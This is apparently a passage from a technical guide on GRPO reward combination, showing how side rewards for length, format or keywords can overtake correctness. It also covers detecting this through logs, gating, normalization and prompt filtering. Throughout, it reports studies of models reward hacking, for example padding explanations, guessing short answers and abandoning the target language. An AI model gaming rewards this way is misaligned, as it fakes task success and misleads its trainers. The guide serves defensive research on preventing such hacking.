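Averages over all answers mix changes in behavior with changes in accuracy. If correct answers average 500 tokens and wrong ones 900, raising accuracy from 20% to 60% cuts the overall average from 820 to 660, even though neither group's average has changed. A steady drift in length or format within the wrong answers is harder to explain as progress on the task.

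Useful metrics for each difficulty band are the median length of wrong answers, the share that hit the length limit, and the share in the required format. Verma describes a format reward that reaches its maximum while accuracy stays at zero. Repeated phrases can be found without guessing the keyword in advance, by counting how many wrong answers contain each word or short phrase, comparing the counts with those from the untrained model, and sorting by the largest increase. Changes in related words can help too, as when rewarding "Tuesday" made "iron" more common.

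Logging only length can miss padding. The hacked explanations in Arunkumar and colleagues' runs had ordinary word counts, but they named an average of 7.5 facts in one seed and 8.6 in the other, and in one example only three of the facts mattered. It helps to count the items that make up a task's answers, such as citations, tool calls or test cases.

### 6. Read the rollouts that the main reward can't explain

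Sorting the rollouts in all-fail and all-pass groups by advantage, then reading the highest beside the lowest from the same group, shows what the update is reinforcing, because both answer the same prompt. A rare behavior can appear in this comparison before it changes any average, because std normalization gives it a large advantage. In all-pass groups, the correct answers with the most negative advantages are also worth reading.

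It can also help to compare early rollouts with late ones. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted preferences in a model judge, such as a preference for self-praising answers. An AI agent with access to the prompts, rubrics, outputs and total scores then contrasted early and late outputs to find where hacking began. It identified a starting point in all six runs, with an average error of 20 steps. Two monitors that judged each step in isolation missed three of the six. Every run contained a hack, so this comparison doesn't measure false alarms.

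### An invented log

The figures below are invented. Two runs start from the same model and use std normalization with groups of 8. The total reward is correctness plus 0.5 × (1 − length/1000).

| Measure | Both runs, step 0 | Run A, step 100 | Run A, step 200 | Run B, step 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total reward | 0.35 | 0.48 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Main reward | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.48 |
| All-fail groups | 45% | 55% | 64% | 37% |
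| All-pass groups | 5% | 5% | 6% | 33% |
| Side reward's share of within-group variance | 52% | 61% | 71% | 71% |
| Held-out accuracy, independent grader | 24% | 20% | 17% | 46% |
| Average length of wrong answers | 830 | 400 | 60 | 800 |

At step 200 the total reward and the side reward's share are the same in both runs, so these metrics can't be used to distinguish them. The share rose because uniform groups grew from 50% to 70% of the batch. That growth came from the model failing more prompts in run A and mastering more of them in run B.

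Run A is a takeover because the main reward and the independent score both fell, and wrong answers shrank to a few dozen tokens. At step 100 the drop in accuracy could still have been noise, but wrong answers had already halved in length. That was the time to pause the run and read its all-fail groups.

Run B shows ordinary learning so far, since accuracy nearly doubled and wrong answers stayed the same length. But it isn't safe, because brevity now accounts for most of the spread in rewards, and in a third of the groups the update is making the longer correct answers less likely.

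### How much warning the tested signals gave

In Prime Intellect's keyword runs, the within-group variance of the hidden reward peaked within 2 steps of the hack taking off, when 34% to 58% of texts contained "silver". This is true almost by definition, because a reward of 0 or 1 that rollouts earn at rate r has variance r(1 − r), which is largest at r = 0.5, and Prime Intellect defines takeoff as the point where the rate passes 0.5 and stays there.

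The variance therefore peaks when the hack is already in half the texts. The rise before the peak is more useful for catching the problem early, because it took roughly 20 steps and the variance reaches 36% of its maximum when only a tenth of the texts contain the word.

Wang tested an alarm for the collapse caused by the prediction reward. One of its conditions uses entropy, which measures how evenly the model spreads probability over possible next tokens. The alarm goes off once a run has met all three conditions, though not necessarily at the same step:

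- Entropy has declined.
- Prediction accuracy has reached 95%.
- Episode length has reached 95% of the maximum.

Wang set the thresholds on four collapsed runs and applied the rule to 14 others. It flagged all three collapses among them, 73, 53 and 13 steps before the success rate fell permanently to 6.5% or less. It also raised one alarm among the 11 runs that did not collapse. That run later scored 38.6% in the 140-game test, against a baseline average of 44.1%, so the alarm may not have been entirely false.

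With so few cases, detecting three out of three is compatible with a true detection rate as low as 29%, using a 95% interval. Excluding two healthy runs that helped inspire the rule, there was one false alarm in nine, which is compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to 48%. Wang never scored the rule on five collapses that finished later.

The lead times also make the rule look better than it is, because success starts to fall before it reaches the collapse point. Wang found no way to recover a model that had already collapsed, so a warning 13 steps ahead may be too late.

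The thresholds may not transfer, since all three detected collapses involved the same 4-billion-parameter model, the same simulated chores and the same side reward. Episodes that reach the maximum length suggest that the agent is repeating itself until time runs out. But a reward for brevity encourages shorter episodes, and a reward for using a keyword may not change their length. Even in Wang's study, the 8-billion-parameter models that collapsed under supervised predictions did not meet the length condition.

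Requiring several signs at once seems sensible. As a starting point, Verma suggests intervening when entropy stays below 0.10 for about ten steps. But three of Wang's runs dipped below that level without collapsing, and one of them reached 0.04 just before its success rate jumped from 28% to 59%. *Long-MDR* (2026), which trains research agents, treats a sustained fall in entropy as collapse only when the outcome reward has also stopped rising.

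### What these logs miss

Once a hack has fully taken over, its reward no longer varies, so it drops out of the advantages, as *Goldilocks RL* (2026) proves. If every text contains "silver", the side reward's share of the variance is zero, just as in a run that never learned the hack. Variance logs started at that point will look normal. The average side reward and a comparison with the untrained model's text still reveal the hack, which is a reason to save a sample of rollouts before training.

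False passes are harder to see because the log records them as successes. An all-fail group with one false pass looks like a mixed group, so the second check counts its spread as coming from the main reward. False passes also affect the advantages of correct answers. *STAR-GRPO* (2026) points out that an unsupported reward shifts the baseline for the whole group. With std normalization, a lone correct answer in a group of 8 gets an advantage of +2.65, but only +1.73 if a wrong answer also passes.

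Every rollout in a group can pass and still be wrong. Gwak and Ritter acknowledge that this can happen in their majority-vote training, where all the rollouts may agree on the same mistake.

Only an independent grader or a person reading the passing answers can catch these false passes. The hardest prompts are the best place to look, since false passes are most concentrated there. If a tenth of the passes on those prompts are false, reading 22 of them at random gives a 90% chance of finding at least one false pass.

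## Combining rewards so that the main one keeps priority

If the logs show that a side reward is driving the update, the simplest fix is to remove it. But sometimes the trainer needs it, because software can only run a tool call written in the right format, or because long answers are slow and expensive. The trainer then has to decide how to combine the rewards, and the options differ most in uniform groups.

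| Method | All-fail group | Mixed group | All-pass group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, std normalization | Side reward alone decides, at full strength | Main reward dominates if the side weight is small | Side reward alone decides, at full strength |
| Weighted sum, mean-only normalization | Side reward alone decides, scaled by its weight | Each reward counts according to its weight and spread | Side reward alone decides, scaled by its weight |
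| Each reward normalized separately | Side reward alone decides, at full strength unless weighted afterwards | Side reward counts as much as the main reward unless weighted afterwards | Same as all-fail |
| Gating, std normalization | No advantages | Side reward ranks the correct answers | Side reward alone decides, at full strength |
| Gating, mean-only normalization | No advantages | Side reward ranks the correct answers | Side reward alone decides, scaled by its weight |
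| Side reward compared only among correct answers | Side reward has no effect | Side reward raises some correct answers and lowers others | Side reward alone decides; strength depends on the method |

### Lowering the side reward's weight

With std normalization, a smaller weight on the side reward has no effect in uniform groups, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels it. It can also have little effect in mixed groups. *GDPO* trained a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model on about 40,000 competition-level math problems, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and another for staying within 4,000 tokens. With equal weights, GRPO cut the share of AIME answers over the limit from 85.6% to 2.1%. Lowering the length weight to 0.75 or 0.5 changed that share by less than half a percentage point, and it clearly rose only when the weight was lowered to 0.25.

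The cancellation may not explain this sweep. The runs used dynamic sampling, and if the filter checked correctness alone, no group whose answers were all correct or all wrong reached the update. *GDPO* attributes the result to difficulty, since staying under 4,000 tokens is much easier than solving the problem. Another possible explanation is that a weight matters only where the rewards conflict. If a model can shorten most of its answers without losing accuracy, doing so increases its total reward at a weight of 0.5 as well as at 1.

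*Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo and colleagues, 2026) tested a side reward for negative final answers on math problems where only about 5% of the true answers are negative, so it conflicted almost completely with correctness. On Qwen3-1.7B, with side weights from 0.1 to 0.5, every run ended with nearly all answers negative and accuracy of 2–3%, compared with 31% for training on correctness alone. Smaller weights only delayed this result. The 4-billion-parameter model avoided it at a weight of 0.1, so whether a weight is safe can depend on the model.

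### Mean-only normalization

Without division by the standard deviation, the weight has an effect in every group. This change stopped Wang's agents from failing, but in *GDPO*'s tool-calling experiment, it resulted in 0% of the model's output being in the correct format.

The two results are consistent, because std normalization amplifies small rewards. Wang's prediction reward did harm, so the agents did better without the amplification. The tool-calling model needed its format reward, and the amplification had probably helped it learn the format. Without it, a format reward of 0 or 1 had to compete with a correctness reward that ranged from −3 to +3.

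Mean-only normalization therefore suits a trainer who is prepared to choose the weight of each reward. For tool calling, the natural next step is to give format a larger weight. The experiment used equal weights for the two rewards, so it doesn't show whether a larger format weight would have been enough.

### Normalizing each reward separately

Another approach normalizes each reward within the group before adding them:

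advantage = main z-score + w × side z-score

A reward's z-score is the std-normalized advantage it would give if it were the only reward. *MO-GRPO* adds the z-scores with equal weight. *GDPO* allows different weights, then normalizes the sums again across the whole batch because some runs failed to converge without this step.

*MO-GRPO* addresses the case where one reward varies much more than another. In its translation experiment, models translating English into Japanese received one reward for accuracy and another for readability. Readability varied more, and GRPO training favored it over accuracy. A Llama model eventually stopped writing Japanese and produced simple English, which scored 0.99 for readability in one example. A language-model judge preferred its translations to the untrained model's only 35.6% of the time. When each reward was normalized separately, the judge preferred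 the trained model's translations 68.8% of the time.

*GDPO* points out that GRPO can lose information when it combines rewards. Suppose a group has two rollouts and two pass-or-fail rewards, and the first rollout earns neither reward. GRPO gives the rollouts the same advantages whether the second earns one reward or both. Normalizing each reward separately makes the advantages twice as large when it earns both. In the tool-calling experiment, averaged over five runs, separate normalization raised accuracy from 30.2% to 32.8% and correct formatting from 76.3% to 80.7%.

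Separate normalization also gave better math results than GRPO, but the length reward still lowered accuracy. On AIME, a 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 29.8% before training, 23.1% after training with GRPO, and 29.4% after training with separate normalization. The two larger models also finished below their starting accuracy, by 2.3 and 6.8 points.

Separate normalization doesn't help when every answer in a group is wrong, because the main z-scores are all zero and only the side reward affects the advantages. Four wrong answers of 200, 400, 600 and 800 tokens get advantages ranging from +1.34 for the shortest to −1.34 for the longest, the same as with ordinary GRPO.

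In a mixed group, normalizing each reward separately can make a wrong answer score higher than a correct one. Suppose the 800-token answer is correct and the brevity bonus has a weight of 0.01. With an ordinary weighted sum, the correct answer gets +1.73 and the shortest wrong answer gets −0.57. If the trainer instead normalizes each reward separately and adds the results with equal weights, the correct answer gets +0.39 and the shortest wrong answer gets +0.76. Making the bonus smaller before normalization changes nothing, because normalization scales it back up. The trainer has to apply the weight after normalization, and in this group the weight must be below about 0.86 for the correct answer to score highest.

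*GDPO*'s batch step can partly undo even that weight. Let m be the share of mixed groups. If the side reward varies in every group and is uncorrelated with correctness, the batch standard deviation is √(m + w²), so the batch step multiplies each side z-score in an all-fail group by

w ÷ √(m + w²)

With w = 0.25, this factor is 0.33 when half the groups are mixed, 0.75 when 5% are, and 1 when none are. The side reward therefore gets stronger as the main reward stops providing a signal.

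*MO-GRPO* proves that when two rewards are uncorrelated and groups are very large, each reward has the same correlation with the advantage, about 0.71. This is useful when the rewards are equally important, as accuracy and readability may be in translation, but it is a poor default when correctness should come first.

### Gating the side reward

Gating pays the side reward only to rollouts that also earn the main reward. For a main reward of 0 or 1, one common form is

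total = main × (1 + w × side)

Every answer in an all-fail group then gets zero, however short or well formatted it is. *GDPO* gated its length reward, so an answer earned it only if it was correct and under 4,000 tokens. The table gives AIME results for the 7-billion-parameter model.

| Training | Accuracy | Answers over the limit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| GRPO, ungated | 50.2% | 2.1% |
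| GRPO, gated | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| Separate normalization, ungated | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| Separate normalization, gated | 57.7% | 12.3% |

Gating raised accuracy under both methods and relaxed the length limit, as a trainer who puts correctness first would want. With separate normalization, AIME accuracy rose by 4.6 points, or fewer than two of the 30 problems. Accuracy also rose on two other test sets, stayed the same on MATH and fell by 0.4 points on Minerva. The weight also became easier to use, because lowering it from 1 to 0.25 now steadily increased length violations.

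A gate has to cover every side reward that a wrong answer can earn. *GDPO*'s coding experiment gated the length reward but not the reward for code that runs without errors, which a program can earn without doing anything useful. With separate normalization, adding this reward reduced bugs on all four test sets but also lowered the share of tests passed by 0.2 to 3.3 points. With GRPO, the share of tests passed rose on three of the four, so the drop may depend on how strongly the method weights the extra reward.

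### What gating does when every answer passes

When every response in a group passes, each total reward is 1 + w × side. The gated side reward alone therefore determines the update. Normalizing by the standard deviation cancels w, so the side reward acts at full strength even when w is small.

Some side rewards are meant to keep a model learning from problems it has mastered. For this purpose, Tan and colleagues had a language model score the reasoning in correct answers as 0, 0.5 or 1. If the score measures something the trainer really wants more of, a group in which every answer is correct is a good place to teach it.

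A continuous length reward is riskier because the shortest correct answer always earns the most, so the pressure to shorten never stops. The length-penalty collapse described earlier is probably an example. *Think Dense, Not Long* (Peng, Ouyang et al., 2026) includes a GRPO baseline with a gated linear length penalty. The baseline lost the most accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems and the easiest of the paper's four tests. One model's accuracy fell from 81.2% to 76.1% as its answers shrank from 1,683 tokens to 421, and another's fell from 86.9% to 77.2% with answers of 224 tokens. Heavy pressure to shorten answers on problems the model already solves would explain this pattern.

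A reward with a threshold, such as *GDPO*'s 4,000-token limit, is safer. Once all correct answers are under the limit, they earn the same reward, so there is no more pressure to shorten them. Mean-only normalization with a small weight also helps.

### Gates for partial credit

Many main rewards are scores rather than a pass or a failure. Verma describes a search agent whose main reward was F1, a score from 0 to 1 for overlap with the reference answer. A plain sum of F1 and several side rewards had failed, and this soft gate worked:

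total = F1 + F1 × sigmoid(F1) × (sum of side rewards)

The sigmoid function turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Here its output ranges only from 0.50 to 0.73, so multiplying by F1 reduces the side rewards for poor answers more than the sigmoid does. A completely wrong answer gets nothing from the side rewards, an answer with an F1 of 0.5 gets 31% of their value, and a perfect one gets 73%. If every answer in a group has an F1 of 0.2, the side rewards still determine the update. A hard threshold, which gives side rewards only above a chosen main score, would prevent this.

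A gate removes penalties from wrong answers but leaves them on correct ones. In Verma's formula, a perfect answer whose side rewards add up to less than about −1.37 scores below a completely wrong one. It is safer to express the side reward as a bonus or to limit how negative it can become.

*CONCUR* (2026) goes further than a gate by preserving the main reward's ranking of every pair of answers. It replaces the side reward's z-scores with the closest scores that don't contradict that ranking. Suppose three programs pass 50%, 60% and 90% of their tests, and the programs that pass more tests are longer. If "closest" means the smallest total squared change, the adjusted brevity scores are all equal and brevity has no effect. *CONCUR* averaged more than four points higher than *GDPO*'s method across 15 benchmarks on each of three models.

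It also beat a version that dropped the gated side rewards, which is a more demanding comparison. Adding another constraint for cases where the main reward no longer separates the passing answers raised the math score, which suggests that unrestricted side rewards do some harm in those cases. All the evidence comes from one mixture of four tasks. Strict ordering is also a poor choice when a tiny gain in the main score isn't worth a large loss elsewhere.

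### Why the easier reward tends to win

Li, Woo and colleagues use a small mathematical model to explain why a side reward can take over even when correctness is also rewarded. For a single prompt, the model being trained chooses among three behaviors:

- Doing neither task earns nothing.
- Pursuing the side reward always earns it, and also earns the main reward with probability η.
- Pursuing the main reward earns both rewards with probability η. Otherwise, it earns the main reward alone with probability ρ, or nothing.

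η measures how compatible the rewards are, and ρ measures how reliably the model succeeds at the main task when it can't satisfy both at once. If η = 0.1, ρ = 0.5, and the trainer adds the rewards with equal weight, the model earns an average of 1.1 by pursuing the side reward and 0.65 by pursuing the main reward.

Their first theorem states that the probability of pursuing the side reward approaches 1 from any starting point. It makes these assumptions:

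- Both rewards are pass-or-fail, and the three behaviors have separately adjustable probabilities.
- The combination rule treats the two rewards alike, earning one is better than earning none, and earning both is at least as good as earning one.
- Both η and ρ are below 1.
- Each update equals its expected value, with no sampling noise, clipping or KL penalty.

The theorem covers standard-deviation and mean-only normalization, but not *MO-GRPO*'s separate normalization. It also gives no useful limit on how long the takeover can take. In one calculation with highly compatible rewards, it took a million updates.

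The side-seeking behavior has the higher average reward, so the theorem mostly shows that GRPO learns the behavior that the trainer rewarded most. The trainer's mistake is weighting the two rewards equally. Li, Woo and colleagues calculated the largest safe side weight for groups of 8 in which no answer can earn both rewards. The table gives it as a fraction of the main weight.

| Main success rate ρ | Mean-only | Std, model starts mostly on the main task | Std, model starts mostly on the side task |
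|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.52 | 0.29 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.21 | None found |

With std normalization and a success rate of 0.2 or less, the side reward took priority over the main one at every weight tested, down to 0.001, from both starting points, because of the cancellation described earlier. With mean-only normalization, a safe weight always exists if the model can succeed at all, but it must be smaller than the success rate. For a prompt that the model solves once in a hundred attempts, the weight must be below 0.01.

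### Trust-Anchored Gating

Li, Woo and colleagues propose Trust-Anchored Gating (TAG), which chooses one reward as the anchor and gates the others on it. With one side reward, the formula is

total = anchor × (1 + λ × side) ÷ (1 + λ)

At λ = 1, a wrong answer earns 0, a correct answer without the side reward earns 0.5, and a correct answer with it earns 1. Dividing by 1 + λ has essentially no effect under std normalization, so the reward is the gate already described. The paper's second theorem shows that, in the same mathematical model, training now converges to pursuing the main reward for any positive λ, provided that the main reward is the anchor and ρ is above zero.

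TAG's way of choosing its anchor is new. It trains a separate copy of the model on each reward for 300 steps, then measures how far each copy has drifted from the original, using the KL divergence per generated token. It calculates this on text written by the trained copy, because a newly learned trick may never appear in the original model's text. TAG makes the reward that caused the least drift the anchor and discards the copies.

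In every math and programming setting tested with two Qwen models, this procedure selected the correctness reward. The side rewards caused 2.8 to 23 times as much drift as correctness did. Each test copy needed 7.5% as many rollouts as the main training run.

Most trainers already know which reward matters most, so they can skip this step. The step can also choose a useless reward as the anchor. If the model never earns a reward, that reward produces no advantages, so the copy trained on it barely drifts. Li, Woo and colleagues acknowledge that low drift doesn't guarantee that a reward agrees with the true goal.

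Their main experiment trained Qwen3-4B on hard math problems, with a side reward for answers under 200 tokens. The score is pass@4, the chance that at least one of four answers is correct.

| Reward | pass@4 | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0.634 | 310 |
| Equal weights, std normalization | 0.220 | 9 |
| Equal weights, mean-only normalization | 0.212 | 9 |
| Weights 0.9 and 0.1, std normalization | 0.213 | 9 |
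| Equal weights, separate normalization | 0.217 | 9 |
| Paid only if correct and short | 0.219 | 9 |
| TAG | 0.581 | 175 |

Five of the methods produced a model that guessed the answer without any working. TAG avoided this and made answers 44% shorter than training on correctness alone, but pass@4 was about 5 points lower.

Rewarding only answers that were both correct and short failed. This rule never rewarded a wrong answer, but it also gave no reward for a correct answer that was too long. The easiest way to earn the reward was to guess, which worked about a fifth of the time. A gate should therefore leave the main reward intact and add the side reward on top.

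The mean-only result is consistent with Wang's. The mean-only run weighted brevity and correctness equally, so restoring the weights' intended effect couldn't give correctness priority. A mean-only run with a small weight on brevity would have been a better comparison.

TAG's advantage was smaller on Llama-3.1-8B with a limit of 128 tokens. Training on correctness alone gave 76.6% accuracy with one attempt, TAG gave 62.7%, and the equally weighted sum gave between 55% and 62%. That model needed more working than the limit allowed, and a gate can't remove the conflict between answering correctly and staying within the limit.

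Gating also doesn't stop wrong answers from getting shorter. On Qwen3-1.7B, about 7% of responses were short and wrong after training on correctness alone, compared with 39% after TAG. The gate withheld the side reward from wrong answers, so the model must have learned brevity from its correct ones and carried it over to problems it couldn't solve. Accuracy fell only from 31.0% to 28.2%, so most of the additional short, wrong answers would probably have been wrong anyway. On hard prompts, though, shorter attempts may leave less room to find a solution, so the length of wrong answers is still worth tracking when the side reward is gated.

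### Comparing lengths only among correct answers

A gate can still give a correct answer a negative advantage. *DRPO* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with three correct and three wrong answers. A length penalty reduces the correct answers' rewards to 0.73, 0.6 and 0.2, while the wrong ones stay at 0. The longest correct answer's advantage drops from +1 to about −0.2.

DRPO uses a different training objective. It raises the likelihood of correct answers and lowers that of wrong ones, and length only affects how much weight each correct answer gets. The weight is proportional to

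exp((1 − length/limit) ÷ λ)

with the average weight among the correct answers set to 1. The correct answers in the example have 2,000, 2,500 and 4,000 tokens. With a limit of 8,000 and λ = 0.1, their weights are 1.86, 0.99 and 0.15. The longest answer gets less encouragement, but its weight never becomes negative. It can still become less likely, because probabilities compete and the training raises the shorter answers more.

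On a 7-billion-parameter model, DRPO cut the average length by 51%, from 3,053 tokens to 1,502, with a 2.6% loss in accuracy. A conventional length penalty cut it by 38% with a 7.1% loss. Li, Chen and colleagues compared each method with the same method without a length reward, so the methods' different objectives don't account for the whole gap.

In DDCA, Peng and colleagues keep group-relative advantages but calculate a separate length advantage using only the correct answers. They argue that wrong answers distort the usual comparison. If two of eight answers pass and average 4,000 tokens, the usual formula effectively compares each correct answer's length with 1,000 tokens, because the wrong answers count as zero. This reduces every correct answer's advantage by the same amount before normalization, so it doesn't distort the choice between a long correct answer and a short one.

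DDCA also multiplies the length advantage by the share of answers that pass, so the length pressure is weak on hard prompts and strongest when every answer passes. Because DDCA doesn't divide the total by the group's standard deviation, the length weight still controls the size of the length term in all-pass groups. With a weight of 0.2, one unusually long answer among 8 correct ones gets an advantage of about −0.1, compared with +1 for a lone correct answer on a hard prompt.

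On DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, DDCA averaged 68.5% accuracy over four tests with 4,908 tokens per answer. The same training without a length reward gave 68.1% with 6,061 tokens. The table shows what each part contributed on AIME 2025.

| Version | Accuracy | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Full DDCA | 26.5% | 9,616 |
| Without scaling by the pass share | 21.9% | 8,992 |
| Lengths compared among all answers | 25.4% | 11,111 |

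Scaling by the pass share appears to matter more for accuracy than excluding the wrong answers does. But the test has only 30 problems, and accuracy ranged from 23.1% to 24.9% in a separate sweep of the length weight, so differences of a point or two mean little.

Tan and colleagues' PAPO applies the same idea to the quality of reasoning. It adds a z-score for correctness, calculated over all the answers, to a z-score for quality, calculated over only the correct ones. On OlympiadBench, a 7-billion-parameter model peaked at 51.3% with PAPO and at 46.3% with correctness alone. Multiplying the quality score by correctness, which is a form of gating, reached only 46.7%.

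In an all-pass group, the multiplied reward is just the quality score, so std normalization gives exactly the same advantages as PAPO. This contradicts the PAPO paper's suggestion that the multiplied reward does poorly because its advantages almost vanish in all-pass groups with similar quality scores. PAPO's gain probably comes from mixed groups, where it gives quality more influence, while the multiplied reward gives a correct answer with a quality score of 0 no more reward than a wrong one.

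PAPO can still make a correct answer less likely. Suppose 7 of 8 answers pass, six of them tie on quality, and the seventh scores lower. The seventh gets +0.38 for correctness and −2.45 for quality, so its total is negative. Normalizing quality separately among correct answers keeps wrong answers from earning the side reward, but the size of the side term still needs a limit.

Scaling within the group can also exaggerate trivial differences. *Your Models Have Thought Enough* (Han, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives the shortest correct answer the highest length reward and the longest the lowest. Two correct answers of 500 and 510 tokens therefore get nearly the same rewards as two of 500 and 5,000. Mean-only normalization wouldn't fix this, because the scaling happens inside the reward. DDCA and PAPO also rescale within the group. DRPO uses actual lengths, so a difference of 10 tokens barely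 changes its weights.

### Choosing a method

1. Train briefly without the side reward. Correctness training sometimes shortens answers or improves their format by itself. This run also provides the baseline for measuring what the side reward costs.

2. Decide whether a wrong answer should ever earn the side reward. For brevity, speed or style, the answer is usually no, so use a gate that leaves the full main reward in place. A format that the grader needs in order to read the answer is different. If the model hasn't learned the format, it can't pass, and a gated format reward would never pay. Leave that reward ungated, use mean-only normalization with a weight large enough to teach the format, and reduce the weight once the model has learned it.

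3. If no reward has priority, normalize each one separately and apply any weights afterwards. Check the strength of each reward again after any batch normalization.

4. Decide what all-pass groups should teach. If the side reward measures something worth improving without limit, std normalization is suitable. For length, use a threshold, mean-only normalization with a small weight, or a length term with a fixed maximum effect.

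5. Before a long run, pass three invented groups through the actual training code: one all-fail, one mixed and one all-pass. Give the answers different side rewards and print the advantages. With a gate, the all-fail group should give zeros. In the mixed group, check whether any correct answer gets a negative advantage, and in the all-pass group, check that changing the weight has the effect you intended.

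## Removing prompts that are too easy or too hard

Gating keeps a side reward out of all-fail groups but not all-pass groups, and generating the rollouts still uses compute in both cases. A trainer can instead exclude these uniform groups from the update, either by filtering the dataset before training or by using dynamic sampling, which discards uniform groups during training and draws more prompts until the batch is full. Either method removes the side reward's influence in uniform groups only if the filter uses the main reward alone. Several training libraries filter on the total reward instead, or can be set to do so.

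### Filtering before training

The trainer samples k rollouts per prompt from the starting model, grades them, and keeps the prompts whose measured pass rate is in a range such as 20% to 80%. For 17,000 prompts and k = 16, this takes 272,000 rollouts, about the same number as 33 training steps with 512 prompts and 16 rollouts per prompt.

Pass-rate estimates are rough. If a prompt gets 0 passes in 16 attempts, its true pass rate could be as high as 17% at 95% confidence, because a prompt with that pass rate fails 16 times in a row 5% of the time. This upper limit is 31% with 8 attempts and 4.6% with 64. A prompt labeled unsolvable may therefore still be useful for training. At a pass rate of 10%, more than half of groups of 8 contain both passes and failures.

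Prompts near the edges of the band are also often misclassified. With 16 rollouts, a prompt with a true pass rate of 30% has a measured pass rate outside a 20–80% band about a quarter of the time. With 64 rollouts, this drops to about 3%, so it makes sense to run extra rollouts only on prompts near an edge.

The labels also become outdated as the model improves. Suppose training multiplies the odds of success on every prompt by nine. A prompt that starts at 50% ends at 90%, where 43% of groups of 8 are uniform. A prompt that starts at 2% ends at 16%, and its share of uniform groups falls from 85% to 26%. The filter kept the first prompt and removed the second, which is now more useful.

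Bae, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning*, measured this drift while training Qwen2.5-3B on math problems. They selected prompts that the current model solved about half the time, then measured how hard those prompts were for the starting model and the finished one. The selected prompts became steadily harder for both during training.

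They also tried filtering prompts before training, keeping only those that a model solved 20–80% of the time. When the starting model supplied these difficulty labels, the trained model averaged 26.3% over five math tests, the same as without a filter. Labels from a stronger model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, gave 28.4%. One possible reason is that the stronger model's ability lay between that of the trained model before and after training, so its labels matched the trained model's ability for more of the run. However, these are single runs and the gap is small.

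### Dynamic sampling and its cost

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) introduced dynamic sampling in *DAPO*, which describes an openly released training system. In their runs the share of all-pass prompts kept rising, so each batch contained fewer useful groups and the updates became noisier. Their procedure is:

1. Draw a batch of prompts and sample G rollouts for each.
2. Keep the prompts with at least one correct and at least one wrong answer, and add them to a buffer.
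3. If the buffer holds too few prompts for a full batch, go back to step 1 with new prompts.
4. Compute the advantages within each group and update the model.

For a prompt with pass rate p, the average number of groups needed to get one mixed group is

1 ÷ (1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G)

| Pass rate | Groups of 8 needed | Rollouts | Groups of 16 needed | Rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.01 | 8 | 1.00 | 16 |
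| 0.2 | 1.20 | 10 | 1.03 | 16 |
| 0.1 | 1.76 | 14 | 1.23 | 20 |
| 0.05 | 2.97 | 24 | 1.79 | 29 |
| 0.02 | 6.70 | 54 | 3.62 | 58 |
| 0.01 | 12.9 | 104 | 6.73 | 108 |

On hard prompts, both group sizes need close to 1/p rollouts, because nearly all of those rollouts are used to find a single pass.

Dynamic sampling moves on to other prompts instead of retrying the same one until it works, so across a whole dataset it multiplies the number of rollouts by 1 divided by the share of groups that are mixed. The trainer needs 1.8 times as many rollouts if 44% of groups are uniform, as Bay and Yearick expect for Big-Math, and 3.2 times as many if 69% are, as Tan and colleagues saw late in training.

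Yu and colleagues nevertheless report that total training time hardly changed, partly because the model needed fewer steps to reach the same score. Extra answers also add little time to each step if the system finishes generating before it updates, because they are generated alongside the longest answers, which determine how long the step takes. This second argument is weaker when the hardware is already fully occupied, or when the system generates the next batch during the current update. Zhang and colleagues object that the trainer still spends compute on the rollouts it discards, however quickly it replaces them.

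*Reinforce-Ada* (2025) makes a different objection, that dynamic sampling biases training toward prompts of medium difficulty. With groups of 8, a prompt with a 2% pass rate enters the batch 15% of the times it is sampled, compared with 99% for a prompt with a 50% pass rate. But ordinary GRPO has the same bias when correctness is the only reward, because the groups that dynamic sampling discards would have zero advantages. Unlike a filter applied before training, dynamic sampling also keeps the hard prompt in the dataset, where it may produce a mixed group later.

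### Which reward the filter should use

In *DAPO*, a correct answer gets a reward of +1 and a wrong one gets −1. A length penalty also goes from 0 to −1 as an answer's length increases from 16,384 to 20,480 tokens. The prompt filter is based only on the number of correct answers, not on the length penalty.

Suppose all 8 answers in a group are wrong, and one of them has 18,432 tokens. Its total reward is −1.5, while the others get −1. Std normalization gives the long answer an advantage of −2.65 and each of the others +0.38. A filter on correctness discards this group, but a filter on the variance of total reward keeps it, and the update makes the other seven wrong answers more likely.

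A filter on total reward therefore removes the wrong uniform groups. It removes the harmless ones, in which neither reward varies, and keeps those in which only the side reward varies. If the side reward is continuous, such as a brevity bonus, the filter removes almost no groups.

The problem is clearer when the side reward is rare. Suppose 95% of groups are all-fail and 5% are mixed, and the model writes a rewarded keyword in 1% of its rollouts. About 8% of the all-fail groups then contain the keyword, and these groups make up 7% of the unfiltered batch. After a total-reward filter has refilled the batch, they make up 59% of it. Their ratio to the mixed groups is unchanged, but most of a full-sized batch now trains the model only to write the keyword. A filter on the main reward would have removed all of these groups, much as dropping all-fail groups prevented the collapse in Wang's agents.

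The main libraries handle this differently:

- **verl**, on which Yu and colleagues built their system, lets the user choose the variable. The configuration in verl's *Recipe* (2025) uses `acc`, which is accuracy. The alternatives include `score`, `seq_reward` and `seq_final_reward`. Because the recipe adds its length penalty to the reward, a filter on the reward can keep groups in which only length varies.
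- **NeMo RL**, NVIDIA's library, keeps groups whose rewards have a standard deviation above zero, according to NVIDIA's *An in-depth Walkthrough of DAPO in NeMo RL*. The same configuration turns on a length penalty, but the guide doesn't specify whether the penalty comes before the filter. NVIDIA's *An In-Depth Walkthrough of ProRLv2 in NeMo RL*, a recipe for long training runs, also combines a filter on reward variance with a penalty for cut-off answers. Anyone using either recipe should check the order in the code.
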